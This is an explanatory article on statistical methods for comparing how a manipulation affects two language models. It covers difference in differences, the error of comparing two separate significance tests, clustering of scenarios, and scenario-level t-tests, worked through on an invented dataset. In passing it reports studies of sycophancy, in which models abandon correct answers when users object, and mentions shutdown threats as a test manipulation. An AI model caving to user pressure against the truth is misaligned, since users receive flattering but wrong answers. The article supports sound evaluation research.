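# Testing whether a manipulation affects two language models differently

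## The comparison, and why two separate significance tests do not make it

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to small changes in what people write to them. Researchers therefore often study a model by changing one thing in a set of test situations and counting how often it shows a particular behaviour. They may add a threat to shut the model down, reword a request, change an instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that a developer places before the conversation), or have the user insist on a wrong answer. The change is called the *manipulation*, and the simplest finding is that it made the behaviour more or less frequent.

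Researchers often run the same manipulation on two or more models and then want to know whether it affected one more than another. A developer, for instance, may want to know whether a new model gives in to pressure less readily than the old one did. The answer is a difference between two differences, which needs its own test. Researchers in several fields often skip that test and instead infer the answer from two separate significance tests.

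### The design

The experimenter writes S test situations, or *scenarios*. Each scenario has a control *condition*, which leaves the manipulation out, and a treatment condition, which includes it. Both models receive every scenario under both conditions. A language model normally draws its reply at random, so a single reply is a poor guide to what the model tends to do. The experimenter therefore samples k replies from each model for each scenario and condition. Each sampled reply is a *trial*, and the k trials for one model, scenario and condition make up a *cell*, so the study has 4S cells and 4Sk trials. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) marks whether the behaviour occurred in each trial. A cell's rate is the share of its trials in which the behaviour occurred.

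In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects. They drew 20 replies per cell instead of taking each model's most likely reply. A model that drops its correct answer in 20% of draws is still most likely to keep it, so a study that looked only at the most likely reply would record no sycophancy.

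The rest is subtraction. In a given scenario, a model's *per-scenario effect* is its treatment rate minus its control rate. The *interaction contrast* of that scenario is model A's effect minus model B's:

(A treatment − A control) − (B treatment − B control)

The mean of the S interaction contrasts is the *difference in differences*. It equals model A's mean effect minus model B's mean effect.

Comparing the two models under treatment alone is not enough, because a model that lies in 60% of threatened trials has not responded to the threat if it also lies in 60% of unthreatened ones. Subtracting each model's control rate from its treatment rate removes its ordinary tendency toward the behaviour and leaves the manipulation's effect on that model. Subtracting one model's effect from the other's within the same scenario then removes any effect the two models share in that scenario and leaves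 the difference between them.

### Eight invented scenarios

In this invented dataset, models A and B face eight scenarios. The rates come in steps of .05, as they would with 20 trials per cell, and the effects and contrasts are in percentage points.

| Scenario | A control | A treatment | A effect | B control | B treatment | B effect | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .30 | 10 | .25 | .30 | 5 | 5 |
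| 2 | .15 | .65 | 50 | .20 | .25 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | .30 | .45 | 15 | .35 | .65 | 30 | −15 |
| 4 | .50 | .55 | 5 | .45 | .35 | −10 | 15 |
| 5 | .10 | .70 | 60 | .15 | .40 | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | .70 | .80 | 10 | .65 | .60 | −5 | 15 |
| 7 | .85 | .85 | 0 | .80 | .80 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | .40 | .70 | 30 | .35 | .65 | 30 | 0 |
| Mean | .40 | .625 | 22.5 | .40 | .50 | 10 | 12.5 |

Without the manipulation, both models show the behaviour in 40% of trials on average. The manipulation raises this to 62.5% for model A and 50% for model B, so the mean effects are 22.5 and 10 points and the difference in differences is 12.5 points. Model A's mean effect is more than twice model B's, but the interaction contrasts for individual scenarios range from −15 to 45 points, and scenarios 2 and 5 account for most of the gap. Eight other scenarios of the same kind might well have produced a larger gap, or none.

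### Testing each model on its own

Researchers use three standard tools to deal with that uncertainty. A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, as estimated from the scatter of the data. A *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true value were zero. By convention, a result is called *statistically significant* when p is below .05. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the tests used here, the interval excludes zero exactly when p is below .05.

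We can treat model A's eight effects as eight observations. Their mean is 22.5 and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 22.0. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 7.79. The test statistic t is the mean divided by its standard error, or 2.89, which for eight observations gives a p-value of about .02. Model B's effects have a mean of 10 and a standard error of 5.67, so t is 1.76 and p is about .12. Only model A's effect is significant at the usual .05 threshold.

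The tempting sentence at this point is "the manipulation affects model A but not model B". It does not follow. One test compares model A's effect with zero, the other compares model B's effect with zero, and nowhere has anyone compared the two effects with each other. The confidence intervals make the gap in the reasoning visible. Model B's runs from −3.4 to 23.4 points. It includes zero, which is why the test was not significant, but it also includes 22.5, the very effect estimated for model A. So these eight scenarios are compatible with a model B that ignores the manipulation and with a model B that responds about as strongly as model A seems to. A direct test of the 12.5-point difference gives p of about .115. (That this lies so close to model B's .12 is an accident of the numbers.)

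The two separate p-values do not determine the result of the direct test. Each depends on one model's eight effects but not on their order, so shuffling model B's effects among the scenarios leaves the p-values at .02 and .12 and the mean difference at 12.5 points. The direct test uses the contrasts within scenarios, so its p-value does change. If model B's largest effect fell in the same scenario as model A's largest, and so on down to the smallest, the direct test would give a p-value of about .004. If model B's effects were in the opposite order, it would give about .37.

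### Gelman and Stern's argument

Gelman and Stern (2006) made the general objection in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman had already given the central example in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p about .012), while the second is only one standard error from zero and is not significant. The difference between them is 15. Because both estimates are uncertain, their difference is more uncertain than either. If the experiments are independent, its standard error is the square root of 10² + 10², or 14.1, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. If the two true effects were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly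 three times in ten.

The problem arises even when the two p-values are far apart, not only when they fall just either side of the arbitrary .05 threshold. In a later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compared a p-value of .2, which almost everybody would ignore, with one of .005, which most would call very strong. They correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, they would again differ by only 1.1 standard errors of the difference, so somebody could run the same experiment twice and get both results.

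Suppose that two language models respond to a manipulation in exactly the same way, and that each separate test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. If the test results are independent, exactly one will be significant half the time. A researcher who interprets that pattern as a difference between the models will therefore be wrong in half of such studies. Even with an 80% chance of detection for each model, the figure is 32%. A direct test of the difference at the .05 level would give a false positive in 5% of studies.

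Even when two estimates have opposite signs, the difference between them may not be significant. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives an example in which an effect of distance is significant in sentences with complex predicates (t = −2.51, p = .02) but not in sentences with simple ones (t = 0.52, p = .61). The difference between the two effects is −0.16 with a standard error of 0.09, which puts it about 1.8 standard errors from zero, a little short of significance.

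With more than two groups, sorting results by significance can produce patterns that seem to need an explanation but may not. In the 1980s, Blackman and colleagues measured how electromagnetic fields of different frequencies affected the flow of calcium ions out of chick-brain tissue. A magazine article later described Blackman trying to work out why fields of 15, 45, 75 and 105 hertz had a strong effect while fields of 30, 60 and 90 hertz had only a weak one. *Slamming the sham* (2019) treats dividing the frequencies by statistical significance as the mistake. A results table that lists ten language models, with asterisks beside the significant effects, can lead readers to divide the models into "susceptible" and "robust" in the same way.

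### How often researchers make the error

*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and three leading neuroscience journals. Of the 157 articles that had two effects to compare, 78 tested the difference correctly. The other 79 made the error at least once, reporting that one effect was significant and the other was not, without testing the difference. Of a further 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience, at least 25 contained the error and none used the correct procedure.

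These counts measure faulty reasoning, but the articles' conclusions may still be true. In roughly a third of the 79 articles, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues judged that the missing test would have been significant. In the other two thirds they could not tell, and in all of those the non-significant effect had the same direction as the significant one but was smaller, as is the case for models A and B.

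A reader can sometimes calculate the missing test from the published results. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, cite a study of coffee and Parkinson's disease in which men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the risk of men who drank none (relative risk 0.34, interval 0.16 to 0.75), while women showed no such benefit (1.09, interval 0.61 to 1.93). Stated this way, the claim has the form of the error, because it infers a difference between the sexes from a separate result for each. But a reader can use the two intervals to recover approximate standard errors for the log relative risks. The difference between men and women is then about 2.4 standard errors (p of about .02), so the direct test supports the claim.

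The repair works because the men and the women were different people, so the two estimates are independent. Estimates from two language models tested on the same scenarios need not be independent. As the shuffled versions of the invented dataset showed, one also needs to know how the models' effects correlate across scenarios, and a paper that reports only two effects and two p-values does not include this information. Error bars on a chart of the four condition means do not supply it either. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that when the same units are measured before and after a treatment, such bars do not account for the correlation between the two measurements, so readers cannot use them to judge whether an interaction is significant.

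Gupta and colleagues did run the direct test. They took a short instruction to answer concisely and moved it, word for word, from the user's objection into the original question. The move lowered caving by 5.1 points (p = .0025) in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and raised it by 0.7 points (p = .49) in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. On the 188 questions that both models shared, the difference between these effects was 6.1 points (p = .0475). That is just under the .05 threshold, and much weaker evidence of a difference than the separate p-values would lead a reader to expect.

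### When both effects are significant, or neither is

The reverse mistake is to conclude from two significant effects that the models respond alike, or that the second model "replicates" the first. Gelman and Stern also discuss this case, in which two estimates can be equally significant but come from very different amounts of data. Suppose the example above included a third, much larger experiment, with an estimated effect of 2.5 and a standard error of 1. Its result would be as significant as that of the experiment that found 25, since both estimates are two and a half standard errors from zero. Yet one estimate is ten times the other, and the difference of 22.5, with a standard error of about 10, is significant (p about .025).

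Another example comes from Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, which compared objections that named a particular answer with objections that named none, and recorded how often the model ended up with the answer the user had asserted. Naming an answer raised that rate by 48.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 14.1 points in Qwen3-4B. Both effects are significant far beyond the usual threshold, but saying only that both models are affected leaves out the gap of nearly 35 points between them. That gap is only descriptive, since the two models answered question sets of different sizes and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

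Two non-significant effects can also differ significantly from each other. Effects of +15 and −15, each with a standard error of 10, have p-values of about .13. If they are independent, the difference of 30 has a standard error of 14.1 and a p-value of about .03. Something close to this happened when Gupta and colleagues moved a different format instruction in a multiple-choice test. Caving rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B (p = .046) and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The paper gives two p-values for the Qwen3-4B result, .017 in one table and .1025 in another, so whether that effect counts as significant depends on which is correct. The direct test on the 36 shared questions gave a difference of 26.8 points with p = .0059, which is stronger evidence than any of the three p-values for the separate effects.

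Separate tests are appropriate for claims about one model at a time. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports that certain effects differ from zero in each of eight models. For each model, the analysis reduces 847 overlapping pairs of prompts to 66 averages, one per cultural item, and tests those averages against zero. Every p-value is below .001. These tests suit that claim, but they would not support ranking the eight models by their t statistics, because t grows with an effect's consistency as well as its size.

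### Three questions about the same data

Much of the confusion about such studies comes from mixing up three questions, partly because of the vocabulary. In statistics, two factors interact when their separate effects do not simply add up (Berrington de González and Cox). A study of two models on shared scenarios has several pairs of factors that could interact.

Asking whether the manipulation moved model A more than model B means asking whether its mean effects on the two models differ. This difference is the interaction between model and condition, and the difference in differences estimates it. In the invented data, the estimate is 12.5 points.

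The effect may vary across scenarios, which is an interaction between condition and scenario that can arise even with a single model. Model A's effects range from 0 to 60 points. Some of that variation is chance, with 20 draws per cell, and some may be real, because a threat can matter in one scenario and be irrelevant in another. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a closely related problem in medical trials that run at several centres, where the treatment may work better at some centres than at others by more than chance within centres would allow. They recommend looking for an explanation of the variation first. If none turns up, it may be unavoidable to treat the variation as random, which typically enlarges the standard error of the overall effect. Scenarios are like the centres in such a trial. An experimenter seldom cares about scenario 5 as such, but if the manipulation moves model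 A by 60 points there and by 0 in scenario 7, the mean over eight scenarios depends on which eight the experimenter wrote.

Whether the same scenarios move both models is a separate question from whether the models' mean effects differ. In scenario 8 the manipulation raises both rates by 30 points, in scenario 7 it moves neither model, and in scenario 2 it raises model A's rate by 50 points and model B's by 5. If model A responded by 40 points in scenarios 1 to 4 and not at all in the others, and model B did the opposite, both would have a mean effect of 20 points and the difference in differences would be zero, although no scenario moved both models. If instead model B's effect were exactly half of model A's in every scenario, the same scenarios would move both models, but model A would be twice as responsive. The correlation between the two models' per-scenario effects would then be perfect,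 as it would also be if model B's effects were a tenth of model A's.

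## What goes wrong when trials are pooled

The quickest way to test the difference in differences is to throw all the trials together and disregard which scenario each one came from. With 20 trials per cell, the invented dataset has 160 trials for each model under each condition. Pooling them gives four rates: .40 and .625 for model A, .40 and .50 for model B. The analyst then treats each rate as if it came from 160 tosses of one biased coin. The variance of a rate p from n such tosses is p(1 − p)/n (the binomial formula), and the variance of the difference in differences is the sum of the four variances:

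(.240 + .234 + .240 + .250) / 160 = .0060

The square root of this is the standard error, 7.8 percentage points. Dividing the 12.5-point difference by the standard error gives z = 1.61, which corresponds to a p-value of about .11 under a normal distribution.

Suppose the experimenter now draws more replies from the same eight scenarios, and every rate stays exactly where it was.

| Trials per cell (k) | Trials per pooled rate | Pooled standard error (points) | z | p |
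|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 7.8 | 1.61 | .11 |
| 40 | 320 | 5.5 | 2.28 | .02 |
| 100 | 800 | 3.5 | 3.60 | .0003 |

At 100 trials per cell the result looks overwhelming, even though the experiment still has only eight scenarios. The extra trials measure more precisely how the two models behave in those eight, but they provide no information about other scenarios. The direct test on the eight interaction contrasts gives the same p of about .115 in every row of the table.

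### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The binomial formula leaves out the variation in effects between scenarios, so the pooled standard error can be far too small. Only adding more scenarios can reduce the uncertainty from this variation.

The formula also counts differences between scenarios as noise, which makes the standard error too large. Model A's control rate, for example, is .10 in scenario 5 and .85 in scenario 7. All four rates come from the same scenarios, so the subtraction removes whatever raises them all equally. The spread would be noise if each rate came from its own separate scenarios, because one group might by chance get scenarios that produce more of the behaviour.

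A little algebra shows both errors at once. Let v be the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells of a scenario, averaged over scenarios. Let b be the sum of the four variances of the rates between scenarios, and let τ² be the variance of the true interaction contrasts between scenarios. Then:

pooled variance = (v + b) / (S × k)

correct variance = τ² / S + v / (S × k)

The second line assumes that the S scenarios are a sample from many possible scenarios. The pooled variance wrongly includes b and omits τ²/S, the only term that more trials cannot reduce.

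In the invented data, v is .79 and b is .17. With k = 20 trials per cell, chance alone would give the contrasts a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is as large as the one observed. There is therefore no sign that the true contrasts vary, and the pooled standard error of 7.8 points is slightly larger than the 6.9 points calculated from the eight contrasts. With k = 100, chance alone would give a standard deviation of only 9 points. Most of the observed variation would then have to come from differences among the true contrasts, and the pooled standard error of 3.5 points would be half what it should be.

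Inflation from shared questions also appears in real data. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has 50 versions of the same 100 problem templates, each version with different values filled in. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post in ICLR Blogposts, calculated intervals by treating a model's 100 answers as independent trials with the same chance of success, then compared those intervals with the range of scores across the 50 versions. The intervals tended to be wider than the observed ranges. The post attributes this to correlation between answers to questions from the same template. Every version contains the same easy and hard templates, so some of the variation that the binomial formula allows for never occurs.

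### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Two quantities determine how much clustering inflates a standard error. One is the number of observations per cluster, m. The other is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is also the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If all clusters are the same size, the variance of the overall mean is the variance that independent observations would give, multiplied by the *design effect*:

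design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula comes from the variance of a sum, in which each of a cluster's m observations contributes its own variance and its covariance with the m − 1 others. The design effect is 1 when the ICC is 0, so clustering leaves the standard error unchanged, and it rises to m when the ICC is 1, because the whole cluster then carries no more information than one observation. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

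Because (m − 1) multiplies the ICC, a small correlation can matter a great deal in large clusters. A single-trial interaction contrast uses one trial from each of a scenario's four cells. At k = 100, the invented data contain 800 such contrasts, 100 per scenario. Their ICC is only about .037, but the design effect is 4.6, so the 800 carry about as much information as 170 independent contrasts.

The standard remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller (2024) recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for language-model benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. To calculate it, take the ordinary squared standard error and add, for every pair of scores in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the overall mean, divided by the square of the total number of questions. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error. If scores in a cluster tend to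 lie on the same side of the mean, these products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which have several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
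| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H. If each dataset's clusters were equal in size, the ICCs would be roughly .5, .3 and .1, respectively. The design effect also depends on cluster size, which is about 16 questions per passage in DROP and about three in RACE-H.

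Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to the right value as the data grow.

### The clustering that matters is in the contrasts

These ratios are for one model's average score. They do not apply to a difference in differences, because scores can cluster strongly when contrasts do not, and vice versa.

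In the invented data, about a quarter of the variance in model A's control trials lies between scenarios. With 20 trials per cell, that gives a design effect of nearly 6. An analyst who multiplied the pooled variance by this factor would report a standard error of about 19 points for the difference in differences, nearly three times the standard error calculated from the scatter of the contrasts. The estimate would be too large because the correction counts differences between scenarios that subtraction has already removed.

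In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) give an example of the reverse. They simulated about 100,000 units in 100 clusters and assigned each unit to treatment or control at random. The treatment effect was +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. The clustered standard error was .100 and the ordinary one .004, even though the residuals (what remains of the outcomes after the regression has accounted for treatment) had a within-cluster correlation of only .001, which would suggest that clustering could be ignored. The clustered figure matches the standard error expected for the mean of 100 effects with a standard deviation of 1, which is 1 divided by the square root of 100, or .1. Abadie and colleagues also show that when a regression removes each cluster's average level, clustering adjustments are needed only if effects differ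 between clusters. Comparing conditions within scenarios removes each scenario's average level in much the same way.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the differences between two models' scores cluster by subject on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala took the ten best models on a public leaderboard and, for each of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, calculated the ICC of the question-by-question score differences within subjects. The median ICC was only .001, but with about 859 questions per subject, the median design effect was still 1.88. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC was .036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between them came mainly from particular subjects.

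Before the correction, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% probability for four of the nine pairs, and afterwards for six. Each gap involves only one subtraction, model A minus model B, while an interaction contrast involves two. The ICC of interaction contrasts could be higher or lower, and an experimenter has to estimate it from the contrasts themselves.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is closer to the present design because it measures a manipulation's effects on individual test items. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts. Subtracting each model's rate in a fresh conversation from its rate after the earlier verdicts gave 8,387 effects, about 133 per item. The ICC for items was .066, so the design effect was nearly 10 and the effective sample size about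 870. The overall effect survived this correction, but the result for content moderation was less secure. A test that treated every effect as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million, even after correction for multiple tests. Resampling whole items gave an interval for the standardised effect from −0.23 to 0.01, which just includes zero.

Trials can also share a grader or the wording of the grader's prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. Messing also ran a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of chatbot replies, and calculated 95% intervals from one judge model and one prompt wording. The intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons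 per model, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed them around a value specific to that judge and wording.

### Unequal numbers of valid trials

So far every cell has had the same number of trials, so a pooled rate equals the average of the scenarios' rates. When the numbers differ, pooling gives more weight to scenarios with more trials, which can distort the estimate itself.

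This hypothetical example has two scenarios, X and Y. In each, both models show the behaviour in 20% of control trials. For both models, the manipulation raises that rate by 40 percentage points in X and has no effect in Y. The models differ only in how many valid trials they produce per condition in each scenario.

| Model | Valid trials in X | Valid trials in Y | Pooled control rate | Pooled treatment rate | Pooled effect (points) |
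|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| B | 50 | 150 | 20% | 30% | 10 |

The interaction contrast is zero in both scenarios, yet pooling the trials gives a difference in differences of 20 points (z = 3.2). This happens because most of model A's trials come from the scenario where the manipulation works, while most of model B's come from the one where it does not. Collecting more trials in the same proportions would only make the false difference more significant.

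An experiment planned with equal numbers of trials can easily end up with unequal ones. A model may refuse to answer in some scenarios, reach its output limit, or give a reply that the grading program cannot read. If the analysis drops those trials, the number left depends on the model and the scenario. In Temkit's study, the program could not extract a verdict from 28.4% of replies by Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, 22.3% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.05% of those by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen and Claude tended to give long answers saying that the verdict depended on something.

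The losses can also differ between conditions. In the same study, the program failed on 9.7% of replies in fresh conversations and 6.3% after a run of mostly negative verdicts. Such imbalance can create an apparent effect where none exists, even for a single model. Suppose a model shows the behaviour in 80% of trials in one scenario and 20% in another, regardless of condition, and the experimenter runs 100 trials of each scenario in each condition. The pooled control rate is 50%. If the manipulation makes the model refuse in 80 of the 100 treatment trials of the first scenario, and those refusals are excluded, the pooled treatment rate is 30%, so the manipulation appears to have lowered the rate by 20 points.

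Calculating a rate for each cell and then weighting every scenario equally removes both distortions. If a cell has no valid trials, the analyst has to drop that scenario for both models so that they are still compared on the same scenarios. Equal weighting does not help if the lost replies would have differed from the ones that remain. Temkit bounded this problem by counting every unreadable reply as whichever answer would shrink the overall effect most, and then as whichever would enlarge it most. The standardised effect moved from −0.17 to −0.025 in the first case and to −0.32 in the second.

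### When scenarios count as a sample

Everything said about τ² assumed that the scenarios stand for a larger set. Whether they do depends on the claim.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about experiments on language in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers would show participants a few dozen words, test whether the result would hold for new participants but not for new words, and then draw conclusions about the whole language. Clark argued that they had treated the words as *fixed*, as though no others were of interest, and that a conclusion about other words required an analysis that treated the tested words as a sample. Likewise, a study that uses eight threats to draw a conclusion about how models respond to threats needs to treat those eight as a sample.

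*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the two targets *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that work in *New Report*, which defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

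The same distinction applies to the invented dataset. For a claim about these eight scenarios alone, τ² is irrelevant and the only uncertainty is chance in the draws, which gives a standard error of 7.0 points at k = 20 and 3.1 points at k = 100. With 100 trials per cell and the same rates, one could be very confident that model A responds more strongly on average across these eight scenarios. Pooled trials can support only claims about the scenarios tested. Even for those claims, the pooled standard error is a little too large because it still contains b.

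Kotawala goes further and says that if the questions are not a sample, the gap between two models on them is fixed and needs no hypothesis test. That is right for recorded scores. When the models' replies vary randomly, the gap between their underlying rates remains uncertain, but enough trials can make that uncertainty arbitrarily small.

Sometimes the scenarios tested are the only ones of interest. A company with twelve system prompts in use may want to know whether a new model handles a changed instruction better than the old one did in those twelve. Most research claims are broader, but published intervals often hold the tasks fixed. For example, Messing notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computing tasks, calculates its intervals only from reruns of the same tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's own intervals,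 which also allow for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, overlap for all 16 pairs.

Abadie and colleagues base the decision to cluster standard errors on the study's design. They recommend clustering when the researcher has sampled some clusters from a larger population and wants to draw conclusions about that population, or when whole clusters, rather than single units, receive the treatment. Otherwise they advise against it, even when it would change the standard error a great deal. Neither condition applied in their simulation, because the sample included units from all 100 clusters in the population and each unit was randomly assigned to treatment separately. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the 95% intervals based on the ordinary standard error were accurate, while the clustered intervals were much too wide. Researchers can see from the data whether clustering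 changes the standard error, but they need to know the study's design to judge whether clustering is appropriate.

In the design considered here, every scenario appears under both conditions, so the reason to cluster by scenario is that the scenarios are a sample. The sample is seldom random, because nobody has a list of all possible threats from which to draw eight. Miller describes the population behind a benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Treating the scenarios as a random sample accounts for chance variation in which ones were selected, but not for an author's tendency to write similar scenarios. The width of the resulting interval is therefore best read as a minimum for the uncertainty.

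### Scenario families and the level of clustering

Experimenters often produce many scenarios from a few ideas by changing names, numbers or settings. Scenarios from one template or source make up a *scenario family*, and the manipulation may affect them in similar ways. For example, the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 templates. An experimenter who counted them as 5,000 independent scenarios would make the same mistake as the pooled test, which treats trials of the same scenario as independent.

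Suppose the eight invented scenarios came from four templates, with 1 and 3 sharing one, 2 and 5 another, 4 and 6 a third, and 7 and 8 a fourth. The average contrasts of these four families are −5, 40, 15 and 0 points. Their mean is still 12.5, but the standard error is 10.1 points when calculated from four families, compared with 6.9 from eight scenarios, and p rises from .115 to about .30. Scenarios 2 and 5, which account for most of the gap, now count as one observation because they share a template. If the large contrasts had fallen in different families, the standard error would have risen less or might have fallen.

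The right level to cluster on is normally the highest one that the experimenter sampled and that the claim should generalise to. If the templates represent the many others someone could have written, the family is the cluster, and clustering on families also accounts for dependence among the scenarios and trials inside them. If the study covers three kinds of threat and the claim is only about those three, the kinds are fixed and the scenario is the cluster within each.

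Using the largest clusters feasible is common advice in economics, but Abadie and colleagues reject it because it can give needlessly wide intervals even in large samples. Kotawala's results depended heavily on how clusters were defined. The benchmark was too small to separate six pairs with subjects as clusters, five with each subject split in half, and nine with four bands of difficulty. With random groups the number stayed at four, as it should. The difficulty bands came from the models' own scores, not from how the questions were chosen, so by Abadie and colleagues' rule they are a poor reason to cluster.

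An analyst who tries several definitions of a cluster and reports the most convenient one can get almost any verdict, so it is better to choose the clustering level before seeing the results. That requires a record of which template or source each scenario came from. Writing twenty variants of one template adds little if the contrast is much the same in all of them. With only a few families, the clustered standard error is a rough estimate. The figure of 10.1 points is calculated from four numbers, and replacing one template could change it considerably.

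## The scenario-level test

The simplest valid test reduces each scenario to a single number, its interaction contrast, before it tests anything. The analyst averages the k trials in each cell and then makes the two subtractions, which for the invented dataset gives eight contrasts:

5, 45, −15, 15, 35, 15, 0, 0

The direct test in the earlier sections, which gave a p-value of about .115, is a one-sample t-test on the mean of the eight contrasts. The mean is 12.5 points, the standard deviation 19.6 and the standard error 6.9, so t is 1.80. The test has 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of contrasts, because the standard deviation is measured around the contrasts' own mean. The 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from −4 to 29 points.

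None of this is specific to language models. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models on the same questions, contains only routines that are decades old. A linear regression on the individual trials with a model-by-condition interaction gives the same 12.5-point estimate when all cells are the same size.

### Why the test is valid

Suppose the scenarios are independent draws from a larger set, and let δ be the mean true contrast over that set. The contrast observed in scenario s is then

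D_s = δ + u_s + e_s

Here u_s is the difference between that scenario's true contrast and δ, and its variance is τ². The last term, e_s, is the noise from having only k draws per cell, and its average variance is v/k. Both τ² and v are the same as in the previous section. The scenario's difficulty does not appear, because the two subtractions remove it.

The mean of the S contrasts therefore has the variance given earlier, (τ² + v/k) / S. The analyst does not need to know τ² and v separately. Both add to the spread of the observed contrasts, so the sample variance of those contrasts estimates τ² + v/k, and dividing it by S gives the squared standard error. This works even if some cells have fewer valid trials than others, because the variance of the mean depends only on the average of the scenarios' variances and on S.

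Using the same scenarios for both models and both conditions makes the test much more sensitive. In the invented data, this gives a standard error of 6.9 points. With the same rates, the standard error would be 9.6 points if each model had kept its scenarios from control to treatment but the two models had faced different ones, and 15.7 points if each model had also faced different scenarios in control and treatment, for four separate groups of eight. The improvement from 9.6 to 6.9 depends on the two models' effects tending to rise and fall together across scenarios, as they do here.

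*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives comparable figures for the gap between two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. Either pairing the models by problem or averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to about 4 points, and doing both reduces it to 1 or 2.

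### What more trials can do

Extra trials shrink v/k but not τ². The table below shows how much they help for a test with eight scenarios, v = .79 as before, and an assumed τ of 15 points.

| Trials per cell (k) | Standard error (points) | Share of variance due to trial noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 97% |
| 5 | 15.0 | 88% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0% |

The first few trials reduce the standard error greatly. Going from 20 to 100 still helps, but no number of trials can bring it below 5.3 points. For ordinary score gaps, Wang found that noise from random answers typically exceeds the variation between questions once the models are paired, so averaging over trials helps. Whether that holds for a manipulation's effects depends on how much they vary across scenarios.

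If the behaviour shows in a single word, such as yes or no, and the developer makes the model's probabilities available, the analyst can use the probability of that word in place of a rate. This removes all trial noise. Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by setting the *temperature* (the parameter that controls how random a model's replies are) to zero. At zero temperature a model always gives its most likely answer, so every rate becomes 0 or 1. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread rates, this triples the variance between questions. It can also change the mean. If the invented rates belonged to one-word answers, zero temperature would turn the 35-point contrast in scenario 5 into 100 points and the −15 in scenario 3 into −100.

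### The sign-flip test

The p-value of .115 comes from the t distribution and is exact only if the contrasts are normally distributed. With dozens of scenarios, the mean is usually close enough to normal that this doesn't matter, but with eight it might. Some tests don't assume normality.

One of them is the *sign-flip permutation test*. It assumes that if the manipulation does not affect the models differently, a contrast of 35 could just as easily have been −35. The analyst keeps the sizes of the contrasts fixed, tries every combination of signs, and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one.

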